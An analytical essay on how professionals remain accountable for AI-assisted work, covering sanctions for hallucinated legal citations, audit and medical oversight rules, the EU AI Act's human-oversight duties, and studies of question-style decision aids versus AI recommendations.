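In July 2024, the American Bar Association explained in Formal Opinion 512 how lawyers' existing duties apply to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their tools can and can't do. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task, but before filing anything they must check the AI's output, including its citations, and correct errors. Managing lawyers should set clear policies and make sure their staff are trained. The opinion is advisory because each state regulates its own lawyers, but the duties it interprets bind lawyers in states that have adopted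 them.

Some courts have made the duty to verify more explicit. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state court rule requiring verification that the authorities in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". Specialist software doesn't remove the need to check. The library also cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering still produced false material at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer systems may do better.

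In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware court divided the blame within a law firm. Richard Rollo, a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, represented the plaintiffs in a dispute over the payment of legal fees. On January 22, 2026, he filed a brief that he had revised with generative AI. Five days later, the other side told the court that the brief contained fabricated quotations and invented statements of law.

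Rollo admitted the next day that nobody had verified the AI's output, and blamed the oversight on a paralegal's review. He also filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks from the false quotations but kept the false descriptions of what the courts had decided. For example, it still cited a decision about someone using company money for personal benefit to support the idea that people who manage a company usually share its financial interests. Rollo then complained that the defendants should have discussed the errors with him before going to the court.

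The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, rejected all of this in her July 1 order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026). A lawyer's signature certifies that the legal arguments rest on existing law, and the signer can't pass the duty to check them to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program. There was also nothing to negotiate about false citations. Under the court's rules, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional, so Will ordered both Rollo and the firm to explain why they should not be sanctioned.

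Brinsa reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the search tool he had used, which the firm had not approved for general use. He had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and had not looked at the citations himself afterwards. The firm already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. In November, Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally, but spared the firm because she considered its precautions exceptional circumstances. She saw no point in ordering more training for someone who taught the subject. Rollo's clients had already won the dispute.

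Elish's idea doesn't fit this case well. The junior lawyer and the paralegal were nearest to the error, but the court blamed the partner, who had chosen the tool and had two chances to read the decisions, the second when he corrected the brief. The choice not to blame the firm is more debatable. Its policy and training did not stop even the person who led its work on AI from making the error. If courts excuse firms for having a policy, firms have a reason to write one but less reason to check whether their lawyers follow it.

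Other courts have weighed how much control each person had. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors. Courts can penalize clients too. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a case in which the court made both the defendants and their lawyers compensate the other side for the delay. So's (2026) *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use* reports that the European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer in November 2026 over an inaccurate submission prepared with AI.

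The legal scholar Damien Charlotin keeps the most widely used count of such cases. It rose from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December 2025 (eDiscovery Today, 2025, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*) and 2,334 by November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee had listed 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

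The problem may be easing. In his database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He attributes the decline to better AI models and tools, and does not think the total is large, all things considered. But the latest figures are incomplete because some cases take months to come to light. The database covers court decisions about AI-generated material, not every false citation. It also includes people who represented themselves, so it isn't a count of careless lawyers.

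Errors like Rollo's may also be replacing the cruder error of citing invented cases. Software can easily check whether a case exists, and a judge can find out by looking it up. Catching a false description of a real case takes longer, because someone has to read and understand the decision. That requires legal skill, which a lawyer who relies on AI summaries may be using less.

### Auditors and the signing partner

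Audit regulators also hold the signer responsible, but they focus more on the firm. In the United States, the PCAOB's standards make the partner in charge responsible for the audit and for supervising the people who work on it. The partner can delegate the work but not that responsibility, and the standards make no exception for work done with software. Amended standards for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 add requirements for auditors who use technology to analyse data, including how they investigate items it flags.

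The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) holds the partner in charge responsible for the overall quality of an audit. In June 2025, it published guidance on how firms should document their use of AI. An accompanying review found that the six largest firms weren't formally monitoring how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

That gap affects how fair it is to hold the partner responsible. A partner can review the file and question the team, but can't discover from one audit that a tool misses a certain kind of fraud in one company out of fifty. Only the firm sees enough audits to find out. If the firm doesn't check, the partner is signing for a risk that nobody has measured. The partner's situation is closer to Elish's description than the Delaware case is, because the regulator can inspect the partner's file much more easily than it can judge the tool.

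### Medical boards and courts

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American physicians, stated in 2024 that physicians who use AI remain responsible for the care they give and for any harm that results. A physician therefore can't defend a wrong diagnosis just by showing that the software suggested it.

Courts have not yet settled how a careful physician should use AI advice. No rule specifies how long a radiologist should look at a region the software has flagged, or which flags to dismiss. As more hospitals adopt AI, expert witnesses may begin to describe consulting it as normal practice, and physicians could then have to justify not using it. Clinicians can already face criticism both for following the software too readily and for ignoring it, and they have less guidance than lawyers about how much checking is enough.

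### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Under most of these rules, professionals must check, but no one has to make checking possible. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, however, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (quoted in Fischer, 2024, *Promoting Decision-Making Autonomy Through Reflection*).

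Article 26 adds duties for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. A hospital must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep automatic logs for at least six months. If a hospital assigns oversight to a radiologist who has no time to look at the scans, the hospital may be in breach as well as the radiologist.

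These duties cover only some expert review. Medical AI generally counts as high-risk if an independent body has to assess it as a medical device, as is the case for most diagnostic software. The Act lists systems that help judges research and apply the law as high-risk, but not tools for helping lawyers write briefs or for auditing company accounts.

The duties are also not yet in force for medical software. The Act originally set their start date as August 2, 2026 for the uses on its list and August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus amendments delay these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively.

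Even then, Article 14 will not require proof that reviewers resist wrong output. A developer could try to meet the requirement on over-reliance with a warning and some training. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors misled physicians despite their AI training, which suggests that these measures would not be enough.

### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviews 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argues that such policies can do harm. According to Green, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, because they often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong. Green also argues that the policies give governments an excuse to adopt flawed systems. An agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human who makes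 the final decision, and can blame that person if the decision is wrong.

The second objection shows how a moral crumple zone could become official policy. Suppose a hospital's software misses too many cancers to be allowed to read scans alone, so the hospital adds a radiologist and the arrangement looks safe. But the British screening readers, when using AI prompts, typically overlooked most of the cancers that the AI had missed. If the hospital's radiologists did no better, most of the cancers the software missed would still go undetected, and a radiologist would have signed off on each of those scans.

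One reply is that reviewers do catch some errors, and without them nobody would. Radiologists in the MASAI trial, for example, often overruled the software's strongest warnings, sparing many healthy women further tests. Defenders of the AI Act can add that it doesn't rely on the reviewer alone, since it also gives developers and deployers duties that a regulator can enforce.

This reply is convincing when the reviewer can check the output against something reliable, as a lawyer can check a citation. It is much weaker when the reviewer has to find what the software left out. The duties on hospitals help only if someone tests whether the oversight works, because a radiologist with the right qualifications and enough time could satisfy the wording of Article 26 and still miss most of the software's errors.

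Green proposes putting the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public could review the case. A hospital could produce some of that evidence by giving its radiologists old scans with known answers, including cancers the software had missed, and recording how many they found with its output on the screen. If they found fewer than half, the hospital would have to improve the arrangement or defend it openly. It could no longer treat the radiologist's signature as proof that the scan was properly checked.

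## How question-style aids and critiques are built

A hospital whose radiologists miss most of the software's errors could also change what the software shows them. When the software recommends an answer, reviewers only have to check what is already on the screen. Designers of question-style aids and critiques instead want reviewers to work out an answer from the case themselves.

### Reasoning forward and backward

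People who reason forward use their expertise to get from the facts of a case to an answer, while people who reason backward start with an answer and check it against the facts. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built software for both kinds of reasoning, to help airline pilots who can't reach their destination choose another airport. In an emergency, one version ranks the nearby airports and recommends up to three. A pilot who uses it will probably start with the top airport and look for a reason to reject it. Another version makes no recommendations but highlights possible problems at each airport, such as a wet runway, throughout the flight, so that pilots already know their options if something goes wrong.

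Many airlines teach pilots to establish the facts, list the options, weigh the risks and benefits, and pause before deciding. A recommendation helps only with the decision, and a hurried pilot can accept it without taking the earlier steps.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) describes the same difference in medicine. A physician working from symptoms looks for the disease that would explain them, while a physician given an AI system's diagnosis and explanation tries to work out why the system produced that diagnosis. The second physician could understand exactly why the system chose pneumonia and still not know what is wrong with the patient.

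Backward reasoning is often faster and works well when the answer is easy to verify, such as a citation. It is riskier when the reviewer must also notice what is missing from the answer.

### Aids that ask questions

Fischer and colleagues built their taxonomy of questions from two existing lists. One was a list of Socratic questions, which teachers use to systematically probe parts of a student's argument, such as its assumptions, evidence and implications. The other was a bank of more than 50 questions people commonly ask about AI systems, such as why a system made a particular prediction. Designers normally use the bank to choose an explanation that answers the user's question. Fischer and colleagues reversed the process, using the information in an explanation to write a question for the user.

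The result has ten dimensions, each covering something a reviewer could reflect on. The examples below are adapted from their medical questions.

| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Case information | When did the patient have the earlier operation? |
| Relevance of the data | Does this symptom matter for this patient? |
| Dataset | Does the system's data leave out something important, such as body weight? |
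| Causal structure of the recommendation | Does the diagnosis follow from the symptom? |
| Alternatives | Could the patient have a different condition? |
| The reviewer's assumptions | What are you taking for granted? |
| Preferences of the people affected | Does the patient strongly prefer one treatment? |
| Consequences | Could this treatment have effects you don't intend? |
| Possible changes | Could a smaller step first make the treatment more likely to work? |
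| Model behaviour | Would you choose the same treatment for someone five years older? |

Some of these questions encourage forward reasoning more than others. A reviewer has to go back to the case to consider what the patient would prefer, but still starts from the machine's diagnosis when considering whether it follows from a symptom.

An orthopaedic surgeon and an orthopaedic researcher reviewed the taxonomy and thought it was relevant. One of them pointed out that software can't easily generate questions about information missing from its dataset. It could display a general question about whether the reviewer has considered everything relevant, but this wouldn't hint at where to look. A question-style aid may therefore be weakest against errors of omission.

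### A prototype for treating back pain

*Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions* (Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2026) used the taxonomy to build a prototype for clinicians treating chronic low back pain. The prototype copied a decision-support system that clinicians had used for several years and added five questions.

The software uses details about the patient, such as age, earlier surgery and whether the patient expects to recover, to forecast how likely each of three treatments is to succeed. It shows the forecasts as bar charts and also calculates them for every other combination of patient details. The clinician picks a treatment and chooses whether to look for a higher or lower chance of success. The software then finds a small change in the patient's details that would greatly change the forecast, and turns that change into a question.

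In one example, the patient does not expect to recover, and surgery has a predicted 23.40% chance of success. If the patient did expect to recover, the predicted chance would be 46.32%. The software displays a question about whether the patient's expectation can change, along with the 22.92-percentage-point increase in the expected effectiveness of surgery if it does. The clinician might then arrange therapy first and consider surgery later.

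That figure is the difference between two forecasts, and it doesn't prove that changing a patient's expectations would produce the gain. Patients who expect to recover may also be less ill. If so, a pessimistic patient who became hopeful would benefit less than the question implies. A clinician who took the figure literally could recommend surgery because an encouraging conversation had made the patient more hopeful.

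The other four questions are simpler. One notes that the patient is 47, close to a warning threshold of 50, and asks whether age is relevant. Another asks when the patient had earlier surgery and on which part of the spine. The remaining two ask how confident the clinician is and whether the forecast has changed their initial judgment.

The questions appear beside the forecasts, so the prototype is a hybrid. The tallest bar works much like a recommendation, and a clinician may anchor on it before reading the questions. One question is about the clinician's initial judgment, but the design doesn't ensure that the clinician formed one before seeing the forecast. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested another hybrid, in which AI-generated questions prompted people to reflect on the AI's suggestions. If a hybrid improves decisions, researchers need to test a version without the recommendation to find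 out how much the questions contributed.

### What the spine specialists thought

Fischer and colleagues showed the prototype to six spine specialists and interviewed them. The specialists generally didn't think the questions would help them reflect on their decisions. They already routinely considered earlier surgery, and they thought the patient's age was less important.

They saw more value in the questions as reminders when a clinician is tired, such as at the end of the day. They also thought the questions could help novices understand the forecasts instead of simply relying on them. For example, earlier surgery can greatly affect the system's forecast. A specialist may consider surgery from 20 years ago negligible, but a novice might not know to ask when it took place.

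From the interviews, the researchers drew five conditions for a useful question:

- It fits the context.
- It concerns something outside the clinician's standard reasoning.
- The clinician can answer it and act on the answer.
- It comes at the right time.
- It doesn't demand too much effort.

The second condition is particularly hard to meet. The prototype builds most of its questions from the patient details in its forecasts, and a specialist has usually considered those details already. The most useful question for a specialist may be about something the software has no record of. A question that teaches a trainee something can also waste a specialist's time, so one fixed set of questions is unlikely to suit both.

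Six interviews can reveal problems with a design, but they can't establish whether it changes decisions. The specialists knew the original system well, so their doubts are still worth taking seriously. But experts may underestimate how often they forget a routine check, and a reminder would help in those cases.

### Writing the questions with a language model

The prototype's questions follow fixed templates, so Fischer and colleagues added a language model to make them more flexible. After the system makes a forecast, a technique called LIME estimates how much each patient detail counted for or against it. The software passes the forecast and these estimates to the language model, with instructions to write a short question. One of the resulting questions was why the clinician would favour non-surgical care despite the patient's earlier surgery, neuromuscular conditions and expectations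 about recovery.

A few of the questions mentioned details that weren't in the dataset, such as haemoglobin levels. A clinician might waste time looking for a blood test that nobody had ordered, or assume the system had access to a worrying result. Fischer and colleagues suggest having the model retrieve relevant medical information before it writes a question. A simpler safeguard would be to reject any question that mentions a detail missing from the patient's record.

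That safeguard would have a drawback, because the clinician has sometimes overlooked a missing blood test. But the clinician can't tell whether the model has identified a real gap or produced a medical term that often appears in similar text. The software could at least label questions about information it doesn't have.

This risk was predictable. The earlier position paper *Questioning AI* (Fischer, 2024) avoided language models because their output might be too unreliable, and the 2025 taxonomy also advised against them. The later version limits the risk by giving the model a forecast and an explanation to work from, but doesn't remove it.

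### Evidence for and against each option

Miller proposes that reviewers suggest the answers and software supply the evidence. He compares two imaginary friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are planning, then gives you evidence for and against that plan and any alternative you raise.

Miller thinks most explanations of AI recommendations resemble Bluster's advice, because they give reasons for the recommended answer and against the others. His alternative, evaluative AI, would give reasons for and against every option. When he described the two friends, Bluster and Prudence, during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. But people may like Prudence's advice without making better decisions with it.

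He illustrates the idea with a simple prototype for diagnosing skin lesions. The software starts with a photograph and details such as where the lesion is on the body. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, and the physician chooses which to explore. For basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, it shows the evidence in favour (the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back) and against (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). The physician can examine the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

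Miller's best support for showing contrary evidence is Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

The design could still steer the physician. If the software lists five points in favour of one diagnosis and one in favour of each of the others, the physician can easily infer its answer. Highlighting three diagnoses also discourages the physician from exploring the other four. If the correct diagnosis is one of those four, the physician could weigh all the displayed evidence carefully and still be wrong. Highlighting more diagnoses would reduce this risk but give the physician more work.

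Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that his approach will probably take more effort than following a recommendation. He intends it for infrequent, fairly high-stakes decisions where the reviewer has time to explore. That probably rules out using it for every mammogram in a screening programme.

An aid can also provide evidence before the reviewer has suggested an answer. Zhang and colleagues describe software by Lindvall and colleagues that guides pathologists to parts of a tissue image that may contain a tumour. The software doesn't show whether it has classified those parts as tumour or how confident it is. Its designers set it to catch as many tumours as possible, even if that meant more false alarms, so a pathologist who finds nothing in the suggested regions can be fairly sure that the rest is clear. This reduces searching, but a pathologist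 who relies on it will miss any tumour outside those regions.

### Making the reviewer decide, wait or ask

Cognitive forcing interrupts a person's quick, habitual judgment at the moment of decision. The idea came from medicine, where it includes checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and instructions to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, adapted it for AI recommendations. Their participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. The researchers tried three ways of delaying the AI's suggestion and explanation:

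- **Decide first.** Participants chose without help, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait.** Participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **Ask.** Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Hospitals already use similar arrangements. The physicians in Everett's AI-second group decided first, and MASAI's radiologists had to turn on the marks at the end of a reading.

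None of these designs changes the content of the advice. Miller therefore describes cognitive forcing as Bluster pausing before giving an opinion. The reviewer may reason forward during the pause, but then sees one recommended answer and has to judge it. Zhang and colleagues object instead that reviewers get no support while thinking independently, when they might need it most. Gajos and Mamykina avoided this in their nutrition experiments by showing the explanation and withholding the recommendation altogether.

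Reviewers can also complete these steps without thinking, by entering a careless first answer, looking away for 30 seconds or clicking the button immediately. The radiologists in Gommers's eye-tracking study took about 30 seconds to read a mammogram, so a 30-second wait would add little time if they read the scan during it. If they didn't, 300 mammograms a week would add two and a half hours of waiting.

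Buçinca and colleagues found, as they had expected, that stricter designs made people think harder but were less popular. If a hospital lets staff switch the delay off, some of them will probably do so.

Miller also questions the theory behind these designs. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, analytical thinking, and cognitive forcing aims to replace the first with the second. But much of expertise is fast recognition. Miller cites a study of gastroenterology diagnoses in which intuition significantly outperformed systematic testing of hypotheses. Buçinca and colleagues agree that intuition is an important part of expertise but point out that experts' shortcuts can also mislead them. An experienced reviewer can give a first answer quickly, so asking for one leaves room for intuition, whereas requiring a long checklist before every decision may not.

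*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) proposes a related idea, "friction-induced AI", which would stop people from using a generated solution immediately. For programming, it suggests breaking the code into parts and guiding the user through the decisions behind each one. Unlike a 30-second timer, this gives the user something specific to do during the delay.

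### Critiquing a finished plan

Early medical AI programs mostly took a description of a patient and produced a diagnosis or treatment plan. In the 1980s, researchers tried having the physician write the plan and the program comment on it. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Perry Miller, 1983) described ATTENDING, a program that critiqued a physician's plan for anaesthesia and discussed its risks and trade-offs. Miller thought a critiquing program had social, medical and legal advantages over one that in effect tried to tell physicians how to practise. Later versions covered mechanical ventilation and drugs for high blood pressure, according to the grant database Grantome.

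Gertner (1994), in *Critiquing*, explains how such a program can work in an emergency. In her example, an inexperienced surgeon treating a patient in shock from an abdominal gunshot wound plans a CT scan before operating. A senior colleague points out that an abdominal X-ray would give the same information faster, and that a chest X-ray would show whether the bullet had travelled upwards.

Gertner's program, TraumaTIQ, was designed to give similar advice. It inferred the physician's goals from their orders, then compared the physician's plan with one from TraumAID, an existing program for treating severe injuries. It filtered out trivial differences and wrote short comments on the rest. Staff often need time to prepare a test after a physician orders it, so the physician could still cancel the order.

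Expert judges found TraumAID's plans unacceptable in only four of 97 cases, compared with 14 for the actual care. Gertner still favored having the program critique physicians' plans over having physicians follow its own, arguing that physicians tend to reject software that challenges their judgment and that a patient's injuries seldom have only one correct treatment. A critiquing program can accept several reasonable plans and comment only on serious problems.

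If the program comments only on serious problems, the physician may take silence as approval and check the plan less carefully. Radiologists using older mammography software had the same problem with scans the software left unmarked. But physicians may start to ignore a program that comments on everything. A critique also comes too late to prevent physicians from anchoring on their first plan, though it may help them abandon that plan.

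Older critiquing programs needed information in a form their rules could handle, but language models can respond to ordinary prose. Reicherts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, built ExtendAI for people choosing investment funds. The user writes down which funds they plan to buy or sell and why. GPT-4o receives this text along with the user's current investments, details of 31 funds and a profile of the investor. It returns the user's text with comments added in bold, for instance about risks the user has not considered.

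Reicherts and colleagues wanted the comments to point out gaps in the reasoning without recommending particular funds, but when they tested the instructions, the model occasionally recommended some anyway. Someone reading such a comment gets a recommendation that looks like feedback on their own ideas.

A critique also requires the AI to read the reviewer's answer. If the AI then repeats that answer, as the AI in Everett's trial often did, it will endorse the mistakes it should catch. TraumaTIQ was partly protected from this because it compared the physician's plan with TraumAID's plan. A language model could similarly analyse the case before reading the reviewer's answer.

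### When a question carries a recommendation

Advice phrased as a question can still reveal the answer. Suppose a physician has diagnosed pneumonia in a breathless patient with a swollen calf. An AI system has identified a possible blood clot in the lung and would recommend a CT scan. The table shows four ways the system could respond.

| Form | What the physician reads | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
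| Recommendation | "Order a CT scan for a blood clot in the lung." | The suspected diagnosis and the next step |
| Leading question | "Could the swollen calf mean there is a clot in the lung?" | The suspected diagnosis and the evidence for it |
| Critique | "Pneumonia doesn't explain the swollen calf." | A weakness in the physician's diagnosis |
| Open question | "What does your diagnosis leave unexplained?" | No particular diagnosis or finding |

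The leading question will probably help almost as much as the recommendation when the system is right, and may mislead almost as much when it is wrong. The open question is less likely to mislead, but a physician who hasn't noticed the calf may answer "nothing" and move on.

How much the critique reveals depends on the reader. An experienced physician knows that a swollen calf can accompany a clot in the lung and will probably guess the diagnosis behind the critique, so it could work as a recommendation. A trainee may learn only that something is wrong.

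Numbers can also make a question leading. One of Fischer's examples asks whether a symptom could change and adds that this would improve the chances of successful treatment by 25%. The question about recovery in the back-pain prototype also makes surgery look more promising. The clinician limits this steering by choosing which treatment to explore and in which direction, but the software still selects which fact to mention. Fischer and colleagues warn that leading questions could result in bad decisions, and recommend involving experts in the field when writing the questions.

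An interface can even steer a physician toward a treatment plan without naming a preferred one. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The physician selects a plan and sees the patient's predicted risk of needing a further drug, along with how often similar patients received that plan. By trying each plan in turn, the physician can find the one with the lowest predicted risk and so get something close to a recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore treat each piece of information on the screen as a separate influence on the physician's reasoning.

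Designers could check how much a question reveals about the AI's answer by showing it to physicians who haven't seen the case and asking them to guess that answer from a list. If the list has five equally plausible diagnoses and the question reveals nothing, guesses should be right about 20% of the time. If they are right 80% of the time, the question is close to a recommendation.

That test would miss what physicians can infer from when a question appears. If the software shows an open question only when it disagrees with the physician, physicians will soon learn that any question means disagreement. Suppose it disagrees in 50 of 1,000 cases. If it also shows questions on 50 randomly chosen cases where it agrees, a question means disagreement only half the time. To reduce that to one in ten, it would have to show questions on 450 of the cases where it agrees, and physicians would have 500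 questions to answer instead of 50.

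## Experiments that compare questions and other less prescriptive aids with recommendations

The most direct evidence for question-style aids comes from lay people judging short arguments with an AI that was never wrong. In a larger trial, critical care physicians made better decisions with one recommended treatment than with a less prescriptive aid, a list of treatments to avoid, even though the recommendation was usually not the best choice. That trial didn't test questions, so the evidence for them still comes mostly from people who are not experts.

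### Questions in place of answers

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 participants judge whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. One group had no help, a second received the AI's verdict with an explanation, and a third received the content of the explanation as a question. The group that received questions recognised flawed reasoning significantly more often than either of the other groups.

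Business Digest's *Don’t believe everything AI tells you* gives figures for one of the arguments, that violent video games cause aggression because a player stabbed someone after losing a match. Half the participants accepted this as logically correct. When the aid instead displayed a question about whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays will be aggressive, 70% spotted the faulty generalisation. The average gain can't be estimated from a single argument, and this one may have been chosen because it worked well.

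The AI in this experiment was always right, so anyone who always agreed with its verdicts would have scored 100%. People who received verdicts did worse than people who received questions, so they must have under-relied on the AI by rejecting some correct verdicts. One plausible reason is that people dislike being told that an argument for something they believe is bad, but will accept that it is bad if they work this out themselves. If so, questions helped by making correct advice more persuasive. The experiment couldn't test whether questions also protect people from incorrect advice, which is the main reason for wanting them in expert review.

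The video game question is also leading, because hardly anyone would say that one violent player proves something about all players. An AI that mistook a sound argument for a flawed one could ask an equally leading question and talk people out of a correct judgment.

The reported gain is in catching flawed arguments, and questions might produce it partly by making people more suspicious of every argument. Suppose half the arguments in a test are sound. If questions raise the share of flawed arguments that people catch from 50% to 70%, but lower the share of sound ones they accept from 80% to 65%, total accuracy rises only from 65% to 67.5%. A radiologist who became more suspicious in the same way would find more cancers but also call back many more healthy women for more tests.

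MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that, among its 210 participants, questions also made people want more information before deciding. In professional work, that could be valuable if it leads an auditor to ask for another document, but it could also lead a physician to order an unnecessary test.

Logic puzzles differ from expert review in a more basic way. The video game argument contains everything a person needs to judge it, so a question only has to point them to the weak step. A radiologist could understand a question about the edge of a shadow and still be unable to tell whether the shadow is cancer. Experts also have routines that lay people lack. The spine specialists who saw Fischer's prototype said they already considered most of what it asked about, which leaves less for a question to add.

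Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* presents Danry's design to product developers as an example of a way to encourage critical thinking. It warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and tells developers to test them with the people who will use the system.

### Questions and unaided skill over a month

If questions preserve judgment, people who have used them should also judge well without the aid. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 lay people for a month as they judged whether news headlines, each shown with an image, were real or fake. At the start, after two weeks and after four weeks, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

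The chatbot's main purpose was to persuade people of the right answer. It raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they used it. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points from the first session to the last, and nearly all of the drop was on fake news. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any conversation, fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance (95% confidence interval from a 15.3-point drop to a 1.7-point rise).

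Every participant used the chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the decline it caused. Participants might have become bored, or the later fakes might have been harder to spot. Tiredness or lower effort explains the partial recovery between sessions more easily than a lost ability does, and is also the more likely explanation for the fall among the Polish endoscopists.

The chatbot asked guiding questions in only some conversations, which Rani and colleagues identified using a language model. Guiding questions were correlated with slightly lower accuracy on fake news while people had the chatbot (−0.18) and higher accuracy on new items afterwards (0.29). This is consistent with questions making the task harder at first but teaching people something.

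The evidence that guiding questions affect accuracy is weak. The correlations come from only 48 data points, 40 of which involved guiding questions. The positive correlation barely reached statistical significance, and the researchers looked at 21 approaches, so at least one such result would be likely by chance. Guiding questions had a stronger correlation (0.46) with accuracy before the conversations. A conversation can't improve judgments that people have already made, so the chatbot may have asked more questions where people were already doing well.

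Other kinds of question had less promising results. When the chatbot asked people how confident they were, they tended to do worse on the next unaided items (−0.42). Fischer's back-pain prototype includes a question about confidence, so this would matter if a proper trial confirmed it. Playing devil's advocate had the strongest negative correlation with accuracy during the conversation (−0.56), but the chatbot did this in only six of the 48 conversations.

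A better test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that gives recommendations. Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiments came close, but their aid provided facts rather than questions.

### Physicians choosing treatments for sepsis

Some of the researchers behind the sepsis prototype in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* have since run a trial with experts. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether less prescriptive advice would protect physicians from an AI system's mistakes. The physicians decided how to support a patient's circulation over the next four hours. Physicians can give fluid, remove it with diuretics, or use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels.

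The AI system finds the 100 most similar episodes in past hospital records and groups them by the treatment each patient received. It then calculates the share of each group that died in hospital and recommends the treatment with the lowest share. The twelve possible treatments combine four choices about fluid with three about vasopressors.

Using the records of 6,928 other patients, the researchers estimated that following the system would have led to better results on average than the original physicians' decisions. In complicated cases, such as patients with abnormal readings in many organ systems, the estimates slightly favoured the physicians, although the difference could be chance. A hospital that looked only at the average would therefore have overestimated the system's benefit in the cases where physicians most want help.

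The researchers then recruited critical care physicians in the United States and analysed responses from 228 of them. Each physician judged four to six written cases, all based on real patients and chosen for their difficulty. Physicians judged one case without AI and saw AI advice on the others in one of three formats, assigned at random. Five sepsis experts had rated each of the 14 to 16 possible treatments for each case without seeing the AI's output. The researchers counted a decision as optimal if it had the highest rating.

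| What physicians saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI | 47.1% | – |

Physicians given one recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12). They also did better than both physicians given options to consider and unaided physicians, but these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.077 for the comparison with unaided physicians, after correction for multiple comparisons). No format was significantly better or worse than working alone.

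Recommendations should do the most harm under these conditions, because the AI was much less accurate than the physicians who might follow them. The researchers expected that a longer list would be more likely to include something useful, and that a warning against a treatment would make physicians reconsider it. Neither happened to any measurable extent.

The trial doesn't give physicians' accuracy separately for good and bad recommendations, but we can work out a minimum. If the recommendation was optimal 31.8% of the time and physicians were right every time it was, they would still have to be right in some of the remaining cases to reach 56.3% overall:

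**(56.3 − 31.8) / (100 − 31.8) = 36%**

Physicians were therefore right in at least about 36% of the cases where the recommendation was not optimal, and probably more, since they are unlikely to have accepted every optimal one. We don't know how they would have done on those cases without the recommendations, so we can't tell whether the suboptimal ones lowered their accuracy.

### How physicians adapted poor advice

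Physicians in this trial often followed part of the AI's advice, whereas most research on over-reliance assumes that people either accept advice or reject it. For example, if the AI recommends more than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a physician who agrees that the patient needs fluid but worries about low blood pressure might keep the fluid and add one vasopressor. That plan is one step from the recommendation on the grid.

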